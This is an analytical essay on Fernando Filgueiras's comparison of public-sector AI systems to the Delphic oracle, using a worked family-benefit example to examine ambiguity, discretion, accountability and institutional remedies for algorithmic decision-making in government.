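# Fernando Filgueiras on AI systems as the "new Pythias" of public administration

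## The article and its comparison with the Delphic oracle

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to allocate benefits, answer citizens' questions and identify suspects. In *New Pythias of public administration* (2021), an article in the journal *AI & Society*, the Brazilian political scientist Fernando Filgueiras asks why public decisions remain open to dispute after governments adopt these systems. He compares the systems to the Pythia, the priestess at Delphi in ancient Greece. People took her utterances as answers from the god Apollo, which somebody then had to interpret. Filgueiras argues that governments turn to AI to reduce uncertainty before they act, as kings did with the oracle, and that the systems' answers also need interpreting.

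### The author and the two versions of the article

Filgueiras is a professor at the Federal University of Goiás and a government official. According to his official CV, gov.br's *Fernando de Barros Filgueiras* (2026), he earned a doctorate in political science in 2007 and worked at the Federal University of Minas Gerais from 2009 until he moved to Goiás in February 2022. Between 2016 and 2018 he directed research and postgraduate studies at ENAP, the federal school of public administration. He joined the Ministry of Education as a director in July 2024, and since December 2025 he has been its director of innovation, digital strategy and knowledge.

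Filgueiras, who warned about AI in public administration, now helps introduce it. He is one of thirteen named researchers and writers of the Ministério da Educação's February 2026 guide to the responsible use of AI in education. The guide, *Referencial para Desenvolvimento e Uso Responsáveis de Inteligência Artificial na Educação* (Dal Fabbro, Sanita et al., 2026), calls for effective human supervision of AI in teaching and for transparent, explainable systems. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.769, de 5 de dezembro de 2025* places his directorate in the ministry's secretariat for information management, innovation and policy evaluation. The ministry's *Portaria MEC nº 526, de 3 de junho de 2026* gave the same secretariat a laboratory, EducaLab, to prototype and develop AI for the ministry's services. The order names neither Filgueiras nor a coordinator for the laboratory.

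When Filgueiras wrote the article, he was at Minas Gerais and affiliated with the Ostrom Workshop, a centre for political theory and policy analysis at Indiana University. *AI & Society* received the manuscript on 25 November 2020, accepted it on 29 March 2021 and published it online on 10 April 2021 in its Open Forum category. The article appeared in the December 2022 issue.

*Inteligencia Artificial en la administración pública*, which Filgueiras published in March 2021 in *Revista del CLAD Reforma y Democracia*, a Latin American journal of public administration, makes the same case in Spanish. The journal received the manuscript one day before *AI & Society* received the English one, and the two abstracts match almost sentence for sentence. The Spanish article is free to read, while the English one is behind a paywall.

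The English abstract also states the method, which is "bibliographic research" from the perspective of institutional theory. Filgueiras applied the existing literature on how public bodies make decisions to AI, without running experiments or doing fieldwork inside a ministry. The abstract's "main finding", an explanation of why automated decision systems go on reproducing ambiguities and uncertainties, is a theoretical argument. Whether real officials and systems behave as it predicts would have to be tested separately.

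Institutional theory holds that people in organisations act within shared rules, routines and roles, and that one cannot explain what an organisation does by adding up the preferences of isolated individuals. The Norwegian political scientist Johan P. Olsen, one of the theory's founders, read the first version of *New Pythias*, and Filgueiras thanks him for his suggestions. This is some reassurance that Filgueiras gets the theory right, but it is not evidence that a theory of committees and ministries applies to software.

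In the Spanish text, Filgueiras asks why decisions on policy and public services stay ambiguous even when governments adopt AI, and what this requires of those who have to govern AI in public administration.

### What Filgueiras means by AI

Filgueiras notes that the literature has no precise definition of AI. He reserves the term for systems that emulate human intelligence to reach a decision and that learn to solve problems better. He excludes the use of code to automate repetitive activities and the "if… then" procedures of ordinary programming. In government, the aim is to make predictions that let a machine decide better than a person would.

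The source of the decision rule matters to Filgueiras's argument. With "if… then" code, an official or a legislator has written the rule, so anyone who dislikes it knows what to challenge. A learning system derives its rule from past cases, and Filgueiras concludes that it exercises the kind of judgement that used to belong to officials.

He does not keep strictly to the definition. He lists lower costs among the benefits AI should bring to government because computers can do "basic and repetitive tasks" cheaply, but he had set such tasks aside. Elsewhere he describes a spectrum of algorithms, from routines that people have programmed completely to systems that learn from large bodies of data and decide on their own. His claims about learning best fit the public systems nearest the learning end of that spectrum.

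### One benefit claim

The argument depends on four terms. One of Filgueiras's own examples, the award of a social benefit, can illustrate all of them. Suppose a mother of two applies for a family benefit and a caseworker has to decide the claim.

The caseworker does not know whether the mother's employer will cut her hours next month. This is *uncertainty*, a lack of information about what is true or what will happen. More data can reduce it, and a call to the employer might be enough.

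The mother's brother sleeps at the flat four nights a week and sometimes buys the food. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether he is a guest or a member of the household, whose wages would count against the claim. This is *ambiguity*, where the same situation has several conflicting interpretations, and another six months of bank statements may not settle it.

If the law permits either reading, the caseworker has *discretion*, meaning she can choose among lawful courses of action in a particular case. Like a police officer, she is also a *street-level bureaucrat*, political scientists' term for a public employee who deals with citizens directly and decides their cases.

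Suppose the ministry gives the claim to a system trained on old decisions. It may well forecast the mother's earnings better than the caseworker could. On the question of the brother, it will follow the reading that prevailed in those decisions or the one its designers chose when they defined a household. Filgueiras writes that such a system determines who has access to a right, and where, when and how. In theory its decision is more rational and free of passions, but he maintains that it will always be ambiguous because it depends on values that people put into the design beforehand. As an example, he asks whether the algorithm took race or gender into account. The people affected will also disagree about what the decision means and whether it is good.

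In this example, discretion has moved from the benefit office to the design team. In *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy describe this shift as a general one. They write that research on public administration had already documented discretion moving from street-level bureaucrats to "systems-level bureaucracies", where information technology automates procedures and so shapes who gets resources and who faces punishment. They think AI speeds up the shift.

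Filgueiras tends to mention uncertainty and ambiguity together without clearly distinguishing them, but his thesis depends on the distinction. If uncertainty were the only problem with public decisions, better data and models would gradually solve it, and the comparison with Delphi would describe a passing stage of the technology.

### From Zahariadis's oracle to the machine

Filgueiras cites the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis as the source of the comparison. Zahariadis's *Delphic oracles* (2016) introduces a set of studies on the multiple streams approach, a theory of how issues reach the political agenda. In this theory, problems, policy proposals and politics usually develop separately, and change becomes likely when a skilled advocate joins them at a favourable moment. The approach derives from the garbage can model, in which timing largely determines which problems and solutions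 meet.

Zahariadis compares policymaking as a whole to the oracle, describing it as "a ritualistic process with ambiguous messages that generate conflicting interpretations". He defines ambiguity as the presence of multiple, conflicting and irreconcilable interpretations, and gives three signs by which researchers can recognise it.

- **Problematic preferences.** People have to decide before they have worked out clearly and consistently what they want. A government may launch a benefit without having settled whether its main purpose is to relieve hardship or to get parents into work.
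- **Opaque technology.** The participants do not understand well how the process works, especially when it crosses several agencies or jurisdictions. "Technology" here means the organisation's way of getting things done, and a ministry that runs entirely on paper can have an opaque one.
- **Fluid participation.** Who takes part varies from one setting to the next, so that being in the room counts for at least as much as rank. If the data analysts attend the meeting that defines a household and the caseworkers do not, the definition will probably show it.

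Filgueiras repeats Zahariadis's phrase about ritual and ambiguous messages almost word for word in Spanish, but he compares the oracle to AI systems within the policy process rather than to the process itself. He calls these systems the "new Pythias", and public managers are the visitors who bring them questions. He also includes the inscriptions at Apollo's temple, 147 by his count, which urged visitors to know themselves, obey the law and do nothing to excess. Visitors were supposed to absorb these values before they asked anything, and Filgueiras uses the values to represent the norms that institutions should set around AI.

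Filgueiras's comparison works for the meaning and justification of a system's output, but badly for the output itself. The Pythia's words were obscure, whereas a benefit system usually returns something plain, such as a refusal or a score of 71. The ambiguity lies in whether the score measures need, whether the refusal is fair and what the office should do next.

An oracle also only advises. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) instead writes that AI systems in public administration often resemble an indifferent street-level bureaucrat. Her comparison suits systems that decide cases themselves, while Filgueiras's suits systems whose output goes to an official, though he too writes that AI can replace street-level bureaucrats. The difference matters in practice to the mother in the example, who cannot ignore a refusal the way a visitor to Delphi could ignore the oracle's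 advice.

Filgueiras leaves out the priests' interest in ambiguity. In the account by Zahariadis, the priests who interpreted the Pythia profited from unclear prophecies. They gathered as much information as they could about each visitor and shaped the oracle to please, because an angry king was dangerous and a satisfied one came back. A prophecy with many meanings also allowed them always to be right. In Filgueiras's version, interpreters help make a hard message usable, and ambiguity is a difficulty that everyone involved would like to manage. The priests' interest in ambiguity raises the question of who gains when nobody can say exactly what an AI system's output means. A supplier could gain by blaming a bad result on how the office used the score, and a minister could gain by blaming the system.

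### What happened before Salamis

To show how an oracle needs its interpreters, Filgueiras tells a story he credits to Herodotus, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC. The Athenian leader Themistocles was sure that he should fight the invading Persians at Salamis, but when he consulted the Pythia, her answer was negative. He consulted her again and received a more puzzling answer, so he appealed to the oracle's interpreters. After Timon interpreted the answer, Themistocles went to war, and the Greeks won. Later in the article, Filgueiras uses Timon as a model for AI, arguing that somebody must critically interpret the machine as Timon interpreted the Pythia.

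In Herodotus's account (*Histories* 7.140), however, Themistocles does not go to Delphi. The Athenians send envoys, and the Pythia, Aristonike, first tells them unambiguously to flee to the ends of the earth because fire and war will destroy their city.

At this point Timon, whom Herodotus introduces as a leading man of Delphi, sees the envoys' despair and advises them to go back with suppliants' branches and ask again. The envoys tell the god that they will stay in the sanctuary until they die unless they hear something better, and they receive a second oracle. It promises that a "bulwark of wood" will survive and ends by addressing "divine" Salamis, which will cause "sons of women to perish". Timon only advises the envoys to ask again and offers no interpretation of the answer.

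The envoys write the words down and carry them home to Athens, where the argument over their meaning takes place before the people. Herodotus reports that some of the older men take the wooden bulwark to be the thorn hedge that once fenced the Acropolis, and conclude that the citadel will be safe. Others take it to be the fleet, but the last lines trouble them because the professional interpreters read these as a forecast that the Athenians will fight at sea near Salamis and lose.

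Themistocles then disputed the professional interpreters' reading. He argued that if the god had meant that Athenians would die at Salamis, the verse would have called it "merciless" rather than "divine". He concluded that the dead would be the enemy's and that Athens should prepare its ships. The interpreters had advised the city to offer no resistance, abandon Attica and settle elsewhere. Herodotus writes that the Athenians judged Themistocles' advice preferable.

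The correction leaves Filgueiras's main point intact and even strengthens it. The Athenians had one text that supported both a sea battle and a mass emigration. No new information about the Persians settled the choice, so this was ambiguity in the strict sense. Asking the oracle a second time had not removed the ambiguity either. The envoys had pressed for a more welcome answer and received one that was milder but harder to interpret.

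The two versions differ in who interprets the oracle. In Filgueiras's version, an expert attached to the oracle explains the message and the leader acts on it. In Herodotus, the experts advise surrender, but the citizens who will have to row the ships or leave their homes hear the rival readings and choose one. A closer modern parallel to Herodotus's account would be a public hearing on what a benefit system's scores mean, where claimants and caseworkers could overrule the specialists. Filgueiras does want users to take part in decisions about AI, and Herodotus's account supports that part of his argument better than his own version does. However, it is a single episode, and Herodotus wrote about it decades after the victory, when everyone knew which reading had turned out well. If the fleet had been lost at Salamis, the same debate would read as a warning against ignoring experts.

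## Why AI leaves public decisions ambiguous: the theoretical argument

The abstract of *New Pythias of public administration* locates ambiguity both in the algorithms' results and in how public managers decide on the design of the systems. Ambiguity in government therefore starts before the system produces a result, whereas the Athenians began arguing only after the oracle had answered. The Spanish text explains how the two sources of ambiguity are connected. Governments adopt AI for one kind of reason, but people judge its decisions by another. Between the adoption and the decisions, analysts and managers who understand each other poorly turn a badly formulated problem into software.

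### Two ways to justify a decision

Filgueiras takes two terms from Olsen and the American organisation theorist James March. Someone who follows a *logic of consequences*, which Filgueiras calls consequentialist logic, compares the options and picks the one with the best expected results. Someone who follows a *logic of appropriateness* asks what kind of situation she is in, what her role is, and what the rules and values of that role require. A caseworker follows the first logic if she pays a late claim because an appeal would cost more, and the second if she pays it because an office should not punish a mother for the office's own delay.

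According to Filgueiras, governments adopt AI by a logic of consequences. Managers turn to it because they face budget pressure and expect faster services, lower costs, more accurate results and capacities that no office had before. Designers tend to think the same way and build their predictions around costs and benefits. Criticism after adoption mostly follows the logic of appropriateness, since it concerns fairness, race, gender and ethical values.

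A system can therefore succeed and fail at the same time. Filgueiras notes that a system that emulates human thinking may repeat racial discrimination on a large scale without becoming less efficient. The manager who bought it to clear a backlog can report that it did so, while a claimants' lawyer reports that it treats some families worse than others. Both may be right, and more accurate earnings forecasts would not narrow their disagreement.

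Filgueiras separates the two logics too sharply. He writes that adopting AI for its consequences becomes "irreconcilable" with appropriateness, but soon afterwards calls for institutions that reconcile them. He probably means that the two can't be reconciled without such institutions. Adopters and critics also don't divide neatly between these logics. Filgueiras lists more impartial decisions among the reasons for using AI, and a critic can object that a system costs too much.

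### A solution looking for a problem

Filgueiras describes public problems as usually badly formulated, unstable, tied to other problems and handled by too many people. "Reduce benefit fraud", for example, could mean catching organised gangs or correcting honest mistakes on forms. A programmer needs a definite quantity to predict. If the ministry has not chosen between the two aims, the programmer will do so by choosing that quantity.

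He uses the garbage can model, which Michael Cohen, March and Olsen published in 1972, to explain how AI gets attached to such problems. In this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice move through an organisation more or less independently, whereas in the usual picture the organisation notices a problem, searches for solutions and picks one. An occasion such as a budget round works like a bin, into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The resulting decision sometimes solves a problem, but it can also go through before anyone has attached a problem to it, or after the problem has moved to another occasion. Cohen, March and Olsen had in mind organisations that show all three of Zahariadis's signs of ambiguity.

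Filgueiras writes that AI systems can be solutions in search of problems. For example, a ministry might have money left in its digital budget in November and a supplier offering a product that scores claims for fraud. The ministry had worried mainly about poor families who never apply for benefits, but the product can only score people who do apply, so by January the ministry is focused on fraud instead. An office may discover a real use for a tool it bought without a good reason, but such purchases make it more likely that a system goes into service before anyone has settled its purpose.

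The Spanish text does not explain who puts AI forward as a solution, but Filgueiras gives an answer in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a short book that Cambridge University Press published in December 2025. He borrows the idea of *instrument constituencies*, networks of officials, scientists, consultants and companies with a shared interest in spreading a particular policy instrument. They promote it whatever the problem, and large technology companies are central to the networks that promote AI. One of his examples is Denmark, where Rosie Collington found in a 2021 study that the main aim of digitalising the public sector had been to grow the country's young digital technology industry as part of an export strategy.

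The addition makes the argument more plausible, since suppliers do try to sell their products. It also moves Filgueiras somewhat away from the garbage can model, in which timing matters more than anyone's plan. In the Danish case, the solution was attached to a problem of industrial policy.

### Analysts and managers

Somebody then has to translate the ministry's purpose into a system. Filgueiras argues that this can go wrong because data analysts and decision-makers have different backgrounds and knowledge, and because public administrations have no established channel for managers to tell designers what they need. As a result, the system's design may not match the policy's design.

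The family benefit from the previous section shows how this can happen. The manager knows that people have fought for years over who belongs to a household, but she does not know that the training data contain a column for household membership. The analyst finds the column already filled in and treats it as a fact about each family, but it records how earlier caseworkers decided questions such as whether a brother who sleeps on the sofa belongs to the household. Neither has been careless by the standards of their own job, yet the caseworkers' judgement has entered the system without anyone approving it.

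More generally, Filgueiras distrusts such records because they come from decisions officials made under uncertainty, which leaves the past itself ambiguous. A system that learns from these decisions picks up the officials' interpretations along with the facts.

### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose the system scores 1,000 claims by how likely the household's income is to exceed the limit, and the office refuses every claim above a cut-off score. The figures here are invented. With cut-off A, the office wrongly refuses 10 families and wrongly pays 40, while with the stricter cut-off B it wrongly refuses 30 and wrongly pays 10.

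The better cut-off depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment. If a wrongful refusal is *w* times as bad, the total harm from errors is 10*w* + 40 under A and 30*w* + 10 under B.

| Weight of a wrongful refusal (*w*) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | B |
| 1.5 | 55 | 55 | Neither |
| 3 | 70 | 100 | A |

Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment should choose A. The data contain no value for *w*. An analyst who picks the more accurate cut-off will choose B, which gets 96% of the claims right against 95% for A. That choice treats the two errors as equally bad (*w* = 1), perhaps without the analyst noticing, and a manager who sees only the two percentages will probably agree with it. Filgueiras makes the same point in general terms in his book, where he writes that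 technical accuracy leaves out policy objectives, public values and criteria of justice.

Better data would reduce the harm but not remove the choice. If it halved every kind of error, A would wrongly refuse 5 families and wrongly pay 20, while B would wrongly refuse 15 and wrongly pay 5. Fewer families would suffer, but the two cut-offs would still tie if a wrongful refusal counted as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. The office would be less uncertain but would still have to make the same choice unless the system made no errors.

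Even the number of errors depends on how the rule is interpreted. Suppose that 20 of the 30 families whom B wrongly refuses have a relative like the mother's brother, and that A pays all 20. The ministry then rules, without any new facts about the families, that such relatives belong to the household, which puts these families over the limit. This means B was right to refuse them and A was wrong to pay them. A now has 10 wrongful refusals and 60 wrongful payments, while B has 10 of each, so B is better whatever weight is given to each kind of error.

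The example also shows a difficulty for Filgueiras, because the logic of consequences can include some values, perhaps including fairness, as weights in the calculation. Other values work as rules. A mother who has a right to a hearing before a refusal keeps that right even if hearings cost more than the mistakes they prevent. The two logics overlap more than Filgueiras allows, but some of what people expect from an office cannot be expressed through *w*.

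Filgueiras expects the people affected to read the letters differently. The mother may take her refusal as an accusation of lying, the caseworker may see it as an ordinary result of the rules, and the finance ministry may see it as evidence that the system saves money.

### Where the discretion goes

Filgueiras mentions the discretion of AI systems only briefly and does not say who holds it once a system replaces a caseworker. In the example, the system produces the scores, but somebody in the ministry or at the supplier chose the cut-off.

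Young and colleagues introduce the concept of "artificial discretion" to help public managers decide whether and how to use AI. They think AI can augment human discretion as well as replace it. For instance, an office could automatically pay all claims with low scores and give the rest to caseworkers, who would then have more time for families like the mother's. They also think AI can promote discrimination as easily as fairness. In their view, the effect depends on how AI is used, so a manager has to assess each case, whereas Filgueiras thinks every use brings ambiguity.

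Vredenburgh is more interested in the moral character of the decisions. She compares AI to an indifferent bureaucrat because most moral discussions of AI in government treat it as a neutral source of knowledge or a kind of policymaker. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka (2017) had already written about indifference in *When the State Meets the Street*, which describes three pathologies of front-line work that he calls the indifferent, the enforcer and the caregiver. He later explained that many officials cannot meet all the demands of their role, so they commit to one dimension of it at the expense of the others.

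Vredenburgh worries that AI can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform. In an office with ten caseworkers, the mother might get an enforcer on Monday and a caregiver when she asks for a review. It is unfair that her money depends on the rota, but the office keeps several ways of looking at a claim. A single system removes both the luck and the variety. Filgueiras, by contrast, is concerned that a decision has too many interpretations. Both can be right, because a ministry might settle on one reading of "household" for every case while the public goes on arguing about it.

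### Is the refusal itself ambiguous?

Unlike the oracle's verses, a refusal is clear. A sceptic could say that Filgueiras has mistaken disagreement for ambiguity, because everyone understands the decision and some people dislike it.

The best reply is that a public decision is more than its outcome, because the citizen also needs the reason. A refusal without a reason could mean that the office counts the brother as a member of the household, in which case the mother can send proof that he rents a room elsewhere. It could mean that the system has predicted longer working hours, in which case she can send her contract. Or it could mean only that her claim resembles claims that caseworkers refused in the past, which leaves her nothing to correct. Anastasopoulos (2025) gives this reply some support in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, where he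 regards discretion that comes with reasons as a core commitment of democratic administration. He uses cases of automated eligibility decisions and sanctions to argue that algorithmic tools govern through statistical regularities, which can obscure responsibility and mishandle unusual cases.

The reply does not support everything Filgueiras claims. The mother partly lacks information, which the office could supply by printing the grounds for its decision in the letter. She could still dispute whether her brother counts, or whether a resemblance to old refusals is a good enough reason, so the ambiguity lies in the justification. Filgueiras also goes too far when he calls such decisions "always" ambiguous. If the mother earned four times the limit without her brother's wages, the office would refuse her on any reasonable interpretation. His argument applies to cases near a boundary, which may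 be common in one programme and rare in another.

### What AI adds

The argument also has a theoretical problem, because March and Olsen found ambiguity in organisations long before any of them used machine learning. If all organisational decisions are ambiguous, AI may have changed very little.

Filgueiras partly accepts this. He writes that AI leaves an old set of problems unchanged and creates new ones. But he also says that ambiguity increases, without comparing the same office before and after it adopted AI.

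In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024), a law professor at Stanford, separates concerns that earlier technologies had already raised from those more specific to AI. Error, bias, gaming and the difficulty of overseeing purchased systems are old concerns that AI accelerates. The more specific ones are that machine learning can draw inferences that violate privacy, and that opaque systems cannot give the reasons democracy requires. By this standard, much of Filgueiras's argument would apply equally to an ordinary database from the 1990s. A ministry could also have bought one without a clear purpose, and its managers could have misunderstood the people who built it. The part of the argument that depends on AI concerns learned rules, which nobody wrote and which officials may be unable to state as reasons.

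Even the choice between A and B predates AI. A caseworker who asks for more proof will wrongly pay fewer families and wrongly refuse more. But her strictness affects only her own files, and a colleague can take a different view. The ministry's cut-off applies to all 1,000 claims, and someone set it before hearing from any of the families. The best answer to the objection is that AI can concentrate an ambiguous choice in the system's design, where it affects many more people.

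Filgueiras overlooks one way AI might make a conflict of values easier to see. Nobody can observe the weight *w* that a caseworker applies, and she may not know it herself. An office that uses scores can check a sample of claims and estimate the errors under each cut-off. If the office is willing to publish the results, citizens could argue openly about the weight.

### Hybrid intelligence

In 2021 Filgueiras wrote that AI systems exercise technocratic authority and called them actors with the power to make decisions. The 2025 book cites the English article and keeps several of its claims, including that machine-learning algorithms are solutions looking for problems. Filgueiras also still thinks that AI leaves the dilemmas of decision-making unchanged, but he now describes AI as an instrument rather than an agent.

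Filgueiras gives two reasons why AI leaves public decisions ambiguous. First, public policy needs political objectives, which people form collectively and no AI can define on its own. Second, designers decide beforehand what actions a system will make possible. He also argues that autonomy presupposes consciousness, which computer systems lack. That argument is weaker, because a few pages earlier he describes an autonomous agent as any system that can decide and act without direct human instruction, and such a system would not have to be conscious.

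According to the book, governments make policy through a "hybrid intelligence" of people and machines working together, rather than handing it over to machines. An official gives the system data or a question, receives an output and responds with new input, and her understanding of the problem changes along the way. Filgueiras mentions ChatTCU, a chatbot that Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts built on the language model GPT-4 and the court's own specialist knowledge. Auditors use it to generate content for audits and policy evaluations. He expects such exchanges to change what officials know and how they reason.

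This revises the oracle image. Visitors to Delphi brought a question to a power outside their city and had no part in how the Pythia arrived at her answer, whereas in the book officials help design the system, supply its data and keep questioning it. The envoys who asked for a second oracle come closest to this, but they could not change how the sanctuary worked. Filgueiras no longer uses the Pythia to make his case, and there is a good reason to avoid the comparison. Likening a system to a priestess who speaks for a god invites people to present it as opaque and also ascribe agency to it. Schmitz and Bryson, two researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, warned in 2025 that bureaucracies put their legitimacy at risk when people do both with AI.

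In the revision, Filgueiras still calls AI an ambiguous technology, because people with different interests and beliefs shape its design and its results for society can be good or bad. He writes that officials, policymakers and developers interact actively in the partnership, while citizens interact passively with platforms whose AI makes decisions about them. In his account, discretion passes to these platforms. The mother who applies for the benefit therefore has no share in the hybrid intelligence; she submits her claim and waits for an answer, much as a visitor did at Delphi.

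## Accountability, opacity and the institutions he proposes

Filgueiras uses the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a caseworker refuses a family's claim because the mother's brother often sleeps at the flat, a tribunal can ask why four nights a week make him a member of the household, and it can overturn the refusal.

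When a system refuses the claim, this relationship fails in two ways. The system has the power to decide, but in Filgueiras's account it is not a person who could justify the refusal to the tribunal or take responsibility for it. The tribunal may also be unable to judge what the system did, since algorithms change and consist of several technical layers. Filgueiras concludes that holding algorithms to account is a matter for experts, which limits who can serve as the forum. The ministry could send an official to speak for the system, but a tribunal without technical knowledge could not tell whether the official's explanation was true.

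### Justifying decisions without opening the black box

Filgueiras doubts that a government could solve the problem by publishing everything about a system, including its code, training data and learned parameters, because governments and companies both keep secrets and most citizens could not make sense of the material. He follows the Swedish researchers Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht, who wrote about AI and public decisions in 2020, and asks only that officials justify the decisions they make when they adopt AI, even if the "black box" stays partly closed. This should lead users and the people affected to see the system as legitimate.

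A justification could be more useful to the mother than the code. She could not work out from a file of learned numbers whether the office counts her brother. If the ministry states that it counts any adult who sleeps at the address at least four nights a week, and explains why, she can check the facts and argue that the rule is unfair. A tribunal can consider her argument without hiring a programmer.

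However, Filgueiras writes mainly about justifying the adoption of AI, and a ministry can give a good justification for adopting a system without telling the mother why it refused her. He also aims for a perception of legitimacy, which an office could create with a persuasive letter that misstates how the system works. Somebody therefore has to examine the system and compare the stated reason for a decision with the actual one. A court of auditors could do this while protecting the supplier's secrets.

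Filgueiras assigns part of the explaining to "knowledge intermediaries", who stand between the designers of a system and the managers and citizens affected by it. He says little about who they would be. They could include a statistician on an ombudsman's staff or a welfare adviser who has learned how the scores work.

### The remedies

Filgueiras wants the people with a stake in a system to decide together whether and how to adopt it. Designers, managers, users and others would meet in a common forum and aim for consensus, which the political scientists Chris Ansell and Alison Gash call collaborative governance. He expects this to build trust and prevent some later disputes about procedures and techniques. It might also stop a ministry from buying a fraud detection product just to use up its budget before the year ends. But this forum should not also serve as the accountability forum, because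 its members would be judging their own choice.

Filgueiras says that once a system is running, citizens should be able to find out how it reaches decisions that affect them. Public bodies should also learn from experience with the system and have citizens' informed consent. Consent is difficult in a benefits office because a mother who needs the money can hardly refuse to let the system score her.

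He also calls for data governance, which gives someone authority over how public bodies collect, store and share data, and makes them responsible for its quality and security. In the benefit example, a data authority might have noticed that the household membership column recorded caseworkers' judgements.

To establish whether a system is valid, he takes five questions from David Hand and Shakeel Khan (2020):

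1. Have people formulated the objective correctly?
2. Is the system free of software errors?
3. Do the data adequately represent the people or cases concerned?
4. Can the system cope with anomalies and the inevitable faults in data?
5. Is it accurate enough?

Filgueiras calls these technical questions and says that governments must also ask whether a system is a legitimate way to solve the problem. However, some of the technical questions also require political judgment. A programmer can look for software errors, but only the ministry can say whether "reduce benefit fraud" is the right objective. Whether 95% accuracy is enough depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is. Even the question about data is partly political, because records of past claims leave out poor families who never applied. Experts cannot answer all five questions on their own, which is a good reason to resist the narrowing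 of the forum that Filgueiras describes.

In a part of the Spanish text on algorithmic governance, Filgueiras asks designers to build human rights into systems, data analysts to follow professional ethics, and managers to understand the risks. His example is China's mobile phone tracking during the COVID-19 pandemic, which aimed to slow contagion but could also cause injustices and create zones of exclusion. The English article, *New Pythias of public administration*, may lack this part, since its reference list omits three works he cites in that part, by Arthur Samuel (1959), Herbert Simon (1969) and Kelly Servick (2020).

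### Rules for a benefits system

These remedies are general, but Filgueiras also supplies a way to make them specific. He draws on *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who co-founded the Indiana workshop with which he was affiliated. In his summary, an institution creates positions, settles how people enter and leave them, and states which actions and outcomes it requires, permits or forbids. It also lays down what happens to anyone who breaks the rules. He does not apply the scheme to a particular system. For the family benefit, it might look like this:

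| Kind of rule | Possible rules for the family benefit |
|---|---|
| Positions | An official responsible for the cut-off, a panel of caseworkers and claimants, and a tribunal |
| Entry and exit | The minister appoints the official. Claimants elect their panel members for two years, and nobody who works for the supplier may stand. |
| Actions | The official must publish the cut-off and an estimate of its errors. Caseworkers may overrule a refusal. Nobody may change the definition of a household without consulting the panel. |
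| Outcomes | Every family that the office refuses receives the reasons in writing. Wrongful refusals stay below 20 in every 1,000 claims. |
| Consequences | If the official withholds the figures, the refusals lapse until a caseworker has decided the claims again, and the official faces disciplinary proceedings. |

The limit of 20 wrongful refusals excludes cut-off B from the previous section, which produced 30, so whoever writes that limit settles the dispute about cut-offs before the panel first meets. The row on consequences also matters, because in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar an instruction without an "or else" is a norm rather than a rule.

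Filgueiras ends his article by returning to the maxims inscribed at Apollo's temple, which are norms in this sense. Visitors had to absorb them before asking anything, and a ministry should likewise work out what it owes to families before it asks a system which families to refuse. Filgueiras writes that shared values could make the Pythia's predictions "concrete (although ambiguous)", and still open to different interpretations.

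The maxims also need interpreting. Filgueiras's list includes both helping one's friends and being impartial, and a caseworker may be unable to do both when a friend applies for the benefit. The maxims guided only the visitors, whereas Filgueiras wants institutions to guide both designers and the managers who consult their systems.

### When the participants disagree

Suppose the claimants on the panel think a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, while the finance ministry thinks the two are equally bad. On the earlier figures, the claimants want cut-off A and the ministry wants B. If they agree on the midpoint and count a wrongful refusal as twice as bad, the weighted errors total 60 for A and 70 for B, so the claimants get the cut-off they wanted. A cut-off between A and B might be a real compromise, but the two sides could also talk for months without either changing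 its position.

Filgueiras has no rule for this situation. If the panel must reach consensus, each side has a veto and the office keeps whatever it was already using. If consensus isn't required, the ministry will probably get its way because it pays for the system. He asks political leaders to win support and encourage participation, but they could also break the deadlock. The minister could choose the cut-off, publish her reasons and answer for them in parliament. Members of parliament would not need to understand the software to judge how much a wrongful refusal matters.

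Filgueiras, Mendonça and Almeida (2025), in *Inteligência artificial e democracia*, later paid more attention to what citizens contribute. They describe a democracy in which individual, collective and artificial intelligence coexist, and they end with democratic solutions people have created for AI's social dilemmas. On this view, disagreement can be a source of knowledge. For example, a claimants' movement might tell the panel something it had not considered, that many brothers sleep on sofas because they cannot afford rent. That could improve the definition of a household, but somebody would still have to decide which definition to use.

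### Who answers for the system

Filgueiras includes sanctions among his rules and mentions designers and developers when he discusses accountability, but he does not settle who should bear a sanction. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that responsibility must always end with human beings. Penalties work on people because they have a lasting wish to keep their liberty, rank and income. A developer can make software respond to incentives, but that response can be removed just as easily. Deleting a faulty benefits system may protect the next family without punishing anyone for the fault.

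Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat something such as an AI system as a moral agent. They argue that these sinks result from choices about technology and organisation, so governments can avoid them. A ministry creates one if it tells the mother that "the system" refused her claim and names no official. Filgueiras's 2021 description of AI systems as actors could encourage people to treat them as moral agents, though he also wrote plainly that they cannot answer to a forum.

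However, naming an official is not enough. According to Schmitz and Bryson, the responsible person needs discretion as well as a personal stake. Without discretion, the person becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control. A caseworker who has two minutes to approve each refusal would be in this position, unlike the official who sets the cut-off.

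Schmitz and Bryson also require that officials be able to check a system's outputs, which they think is possible without understanding its inner workings. For instance, if a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether the system is right. Such checks answer part of Filgueiras's worry about opacity, but they work better for uncertainty than for ambiguity. An office can compare predicted earnings with later payslips, but it cannot check whether a system classified the brother correctly until people agree on what counts as correct.

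Their last condition is that AI should not harm the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability that a public service provides. This is a reason to restrict who may change a system. A new minister could take an afternoon to change a system so that it applies a harsher cut-off to every claim, while ten caseworkers would take longer to change their habits and some might object.

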